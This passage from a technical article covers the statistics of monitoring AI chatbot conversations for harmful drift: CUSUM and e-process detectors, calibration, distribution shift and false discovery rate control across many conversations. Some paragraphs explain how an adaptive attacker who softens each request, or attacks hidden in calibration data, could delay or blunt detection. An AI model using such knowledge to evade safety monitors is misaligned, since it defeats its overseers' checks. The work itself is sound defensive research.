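The conversions above assume independent scores, but a high score in a real conversation often follows another. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, cite many studies in which monitors designed for independent data gave seriously misleading results on dependent data. One repair is to model the dependence and monitor only what the previous score does not predict. In the model they study,

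$$X_t = \mu + \lambda X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where λ measures how much of one score carries over to the next and ε is independent noise. If drift changes only μ, the monitor can run an ordinary CUSUM on *X*ₜ − λ*X*ₜ₋₁.

This repair reveals how little evidence dependent scores contain. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and that drift eventually raises the average score by one standard deviation. The evidence per turn, compared with independent scores that shift by the same amount, is then

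$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda} = \frac{0.2}{1.8} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

The probe that supplied half a unit per turn would supply only 0.06 of a unit. The developer also has to estimate λ, and a value that fits coding sessions may not fit conversations about grief.

An e-process does not need such a model, but it does need an upper limit on the average next score in a harmless conversation, and that limit has to hold even after the most suspicious opening a harmless conversation can have. If scores in harmless conversations average 0.2 overall but 0.6 after several questions about overdoses, the limit must be at least 0.6.

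A higher ceiling can remove most of the detector's power. Suppose the bettor's wealth starts at 1 and is multiplied after each score by 1 plus the score minus the ceiling. With the earlier rising scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the wealth grows to 5.7 if the ceiling is 0.2 but falls to 0.6 if the ceiling is 0.6. A ceiling that depends on the subject would preserve more of that power, but the developer would need to know how harmless scores behave for each subject.

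### A reset that breaks the guarantee

*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that lacks the false-alarm guarantee its formula seems to offer. The monitor follows a small reasoning model solving mathematics problems. At each token, it combines signs of uncertainty and word-for-word repetition into a score *a* between 0 and 1. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system deletes the latest tokens and lets the model try again.

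The monitor starts from a product of bets with a ceiling μ₀ and a bet size λ:

$$E_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda(a_t-\mu_0)\big).$$

This is an e-process, to which Ville's inequality applies, if the average of the next healthy score never exceeds μ₀, whatever came before. The working version takes logarithms and adds CUSUM's reset:

$$S_n = \max\big(0,\ S_{n-1}+\log(1+\lambda(a_n-\mu_0))\big).$$

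Ettifouri and colleagues say that this version is not an e-process. The reset restores the bettor's wealth to one after every loss that would take it below one. Suppose a fair bet turns one unit into 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an average of 1, as an e-process requires. With the reset, the outcomes are 1.5 and 1, which average 1.25. Ville's inequality no longer applies, and over a long enough stream these gains can produce an alarm when nothing is wrong.

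The ceiling caused an even larger problem. The researchers first set it at 0.15, below the average healthy solution's score of 0.23, so the monitor raised an alarm on 93–95% of all solutions. They then raised the ceiling to 0.41, the 90th percentile of healthy scores, but the actual false-alarm rate was still about 20% at a nominal rate of 5%.

The researchers attribute the excess to both the reset and the ceiling, since a percentile taken over all tokens does not limit the average after a particular history. They therefore report the 20% as a measured error rate with no guarantee. The figure is also rough, because it comes from one model and 100 problems, and the calibration and test data were not strictly separated.

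They suggest e-detectors as a formal fix, which account for the value added at each reset by letting the statistic's expected value grow with time. Another fix is to keep the reset and calibrate the alarm threshold on whole conversations, as Sadhuka and colleagues do with whole runs. This works for any statistic and any dependence between steps, provided the calibration conversations are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as new ones.

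One drawback is that the method counts each conversation only once. If the same people contribute many conversations, the developer should count users instead, so 10,000 conversations from 200 users might provide only 200 independent cases. The method also allows a small probability δ that the calibration sample gives a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the limit. With the limit and δ both at 5%, the method guarantees only that the false-alarm rate averaged over calibration samples is at most 10%.

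### A normal level that changes during the conversation

Scores for harmless conversations can also change with the turn number. Schirmer and colleagues name this as a limitation of their single threshold and suggest calibrating one for each step. Calibrating on whole conversations still keeps the overall false-alarm rate within its limit, but most of the false alarms may fall on late turns, and the threshold may be too high for early ones.

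Setting a separate threshold for each turn takes much more data than setting a single threshold for the whole conversation. Suppose the developer wants to limit the false-alarm rate to 5% over a 20-turn conversation and divides it equally, allowing 0.25% per turn. To be 95% confident of meeting the 0.25% limit at a given turn, the developer needs at least 1,197 harmless conversations that reach that turn, compared with 59 for a single threshold. Conversations that last 20 turns may be rare, and they may differ in subject from shorter ones.

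A simpler method uses half the conversations to estimate the average harmless score at each turn, which the monitor then subtracts. The developer uses the other half to set a single threshold for the highest adjusted score in a conversation. Poor estimates for late turns would reduce detection but would not break the guarantee, because the threshold is set on scores adjusted in the same way. The drawback is that only half the data is left for setting the threshold.

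A change of subject is harder to correct for. A user might move from a recipe to a parent's medication on any turn, and a change-point test could flag the higher probe scores as drift. Calibrating on whole conversations accounts for such changes if the calibration set contains enough of them, but it raises the threshold for every conversation. Separate thresholds for each subject would avoid this, but each would need its own calibration data, and the monitor would have to identify the subject correctly.

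### When new conversations differ from the calibration set

All these calibration methods assume that new harmless conversations resemble the ones used for calibration. Xie argues that this assumption is hard to justify in deployment, because users adapt to earlier replies and developers update models and tools.

Xie's remedy is to monitor the calibration itself. When a change-point test finds that the system's behaviour has shifted, the developer may have to suspend the old guarantee and recalibrate. Until the monitor is recalibrated, it can still raise alarms, but its false-alarm rate is unknown. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence requires nearly 3,000 harmless conversations from after the shift, and someone has to check that they are harmless. If one in a hundred were an unnoticed attack, the highest 0.1% of scores could all come from attacks, and the new threshold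 would then miss most attacks of that kind.

The monitor can itself shift the distribution of conversations. Harmless users whom it interrupts may rephrase their questions or leave, so conversations collected before it was switched on may no longer be representative. The developer could leave a small random share of traffic uninterrupted and calibrate on that, but those conversations would have less protection. This sample also would not show how users behave after an interruption.

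The results of Shin and colleagues on average run length hold even if an attacker chooses when the change comes and what follows it, because false alarms concern only what happens before the change. But their analysis of detection delay typically assumes that scores after the change are independent of those before it. An attacker who softens the next request after each hesitant reply violates that assumption, so the developer can have a guarantee about false alarms but none about how soon the monitor will catch this attacker. Live tests with adaptive attackers can measure the delay, but only for the strategies those attackers try.

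### Many conversations at once

A service with many users runs thousands of detectors at the same time, and a long average run length for each does little to limit the share of false alarms among those a reviewer receives. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that any procedure with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. If every conversation is harmless and the reviewer waits for the first alarm, every conversation reported at that moment is a false discovery, and a longer average run length only delays that alarm.

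They therefore limit the false discovery rate relative to the expected monitoring time. For every stopping time τ with a finite expected value, their procedure guarantees

$$\text{false discovery rate at } \tau \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

A reviewer who will wait at most 20 turns and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% should set α to 0.1/20, or 0.005. The reviewer can then stop at any time within those 20 turns, including immediately after an alarm.

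The procedure gives each of the *K* conversations an e-detector and ranks them by their evidence *M*. It reports the top *r*, where *r* is the largest number for which the conversation in position *r* satisfies

$$M_{(r)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha r}.$$

Strong evidence in several conversations lowers the threshold for the next one, because one false alarm is a smaller share of a list of 80 than of a list of one.

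Suppose that the million harmless and 100 harmful conversations in the earlier example all start together and last 20 turns. For the procedure to report 80 of them, each needs a value of at least

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}100}{0.005 \times 80} \approx 2.5 \text{ million}.$$

Dividing the logarithm of the threshold by the evidence per turn gives a delay of about 7.4 turns for the stronger probe and 29 for the weaker one, compared with 3.4 and 13.7 at a run length of 938. With the higher threshold, at most 10% of the reported conversations would be harmless on average, down from 99.6%. If no conversations were harmful, the chance of any alarm in the 20 turns would be at most 10%, whereas about 21,000 false alarms would be expected at a run length of 938. With the weaker probe, however, most attacks would end before the monitor could report them.

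In simulations with 100 streams and a small shift, the procedure found more of the changed streams, and found them sooner, than a CUSUM method adjusted to give similar protection. Each stream had up to 400 observations, many more than most conversations have. The guarantee covers only the list at the moment the reviewer reads it. If the reviewer keeps every conversation that was ever on the list, the share of false alarms may exceed the limit.

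Real conversations start and end at different times. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) presents a method that allows streams to join and leave and keeps the false discovery rate below α at every fixed time. This guarantee suits a reviewer who reads the list of flagged conversations at the same hour every day. It does not by itself cover a system that acts as soon as an alarm appears, because the time of that action depends on the scores. The method also requires the distribution of each score given the past, both before and after the change, which is unknown for real conversations.

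Neither method requires the conversations to be independent, but Dandapanthula and Ramdas require each e-detector to stay valid even when the decision to stop can use data from every other conversation. A news story about a poisoning could break this condition by prompting thousands of harmless users to ask about the same chemical on the same day. If the ceiling on harmless scores doesn't account for such days, many scores could rise together and fill the list with false alarms.
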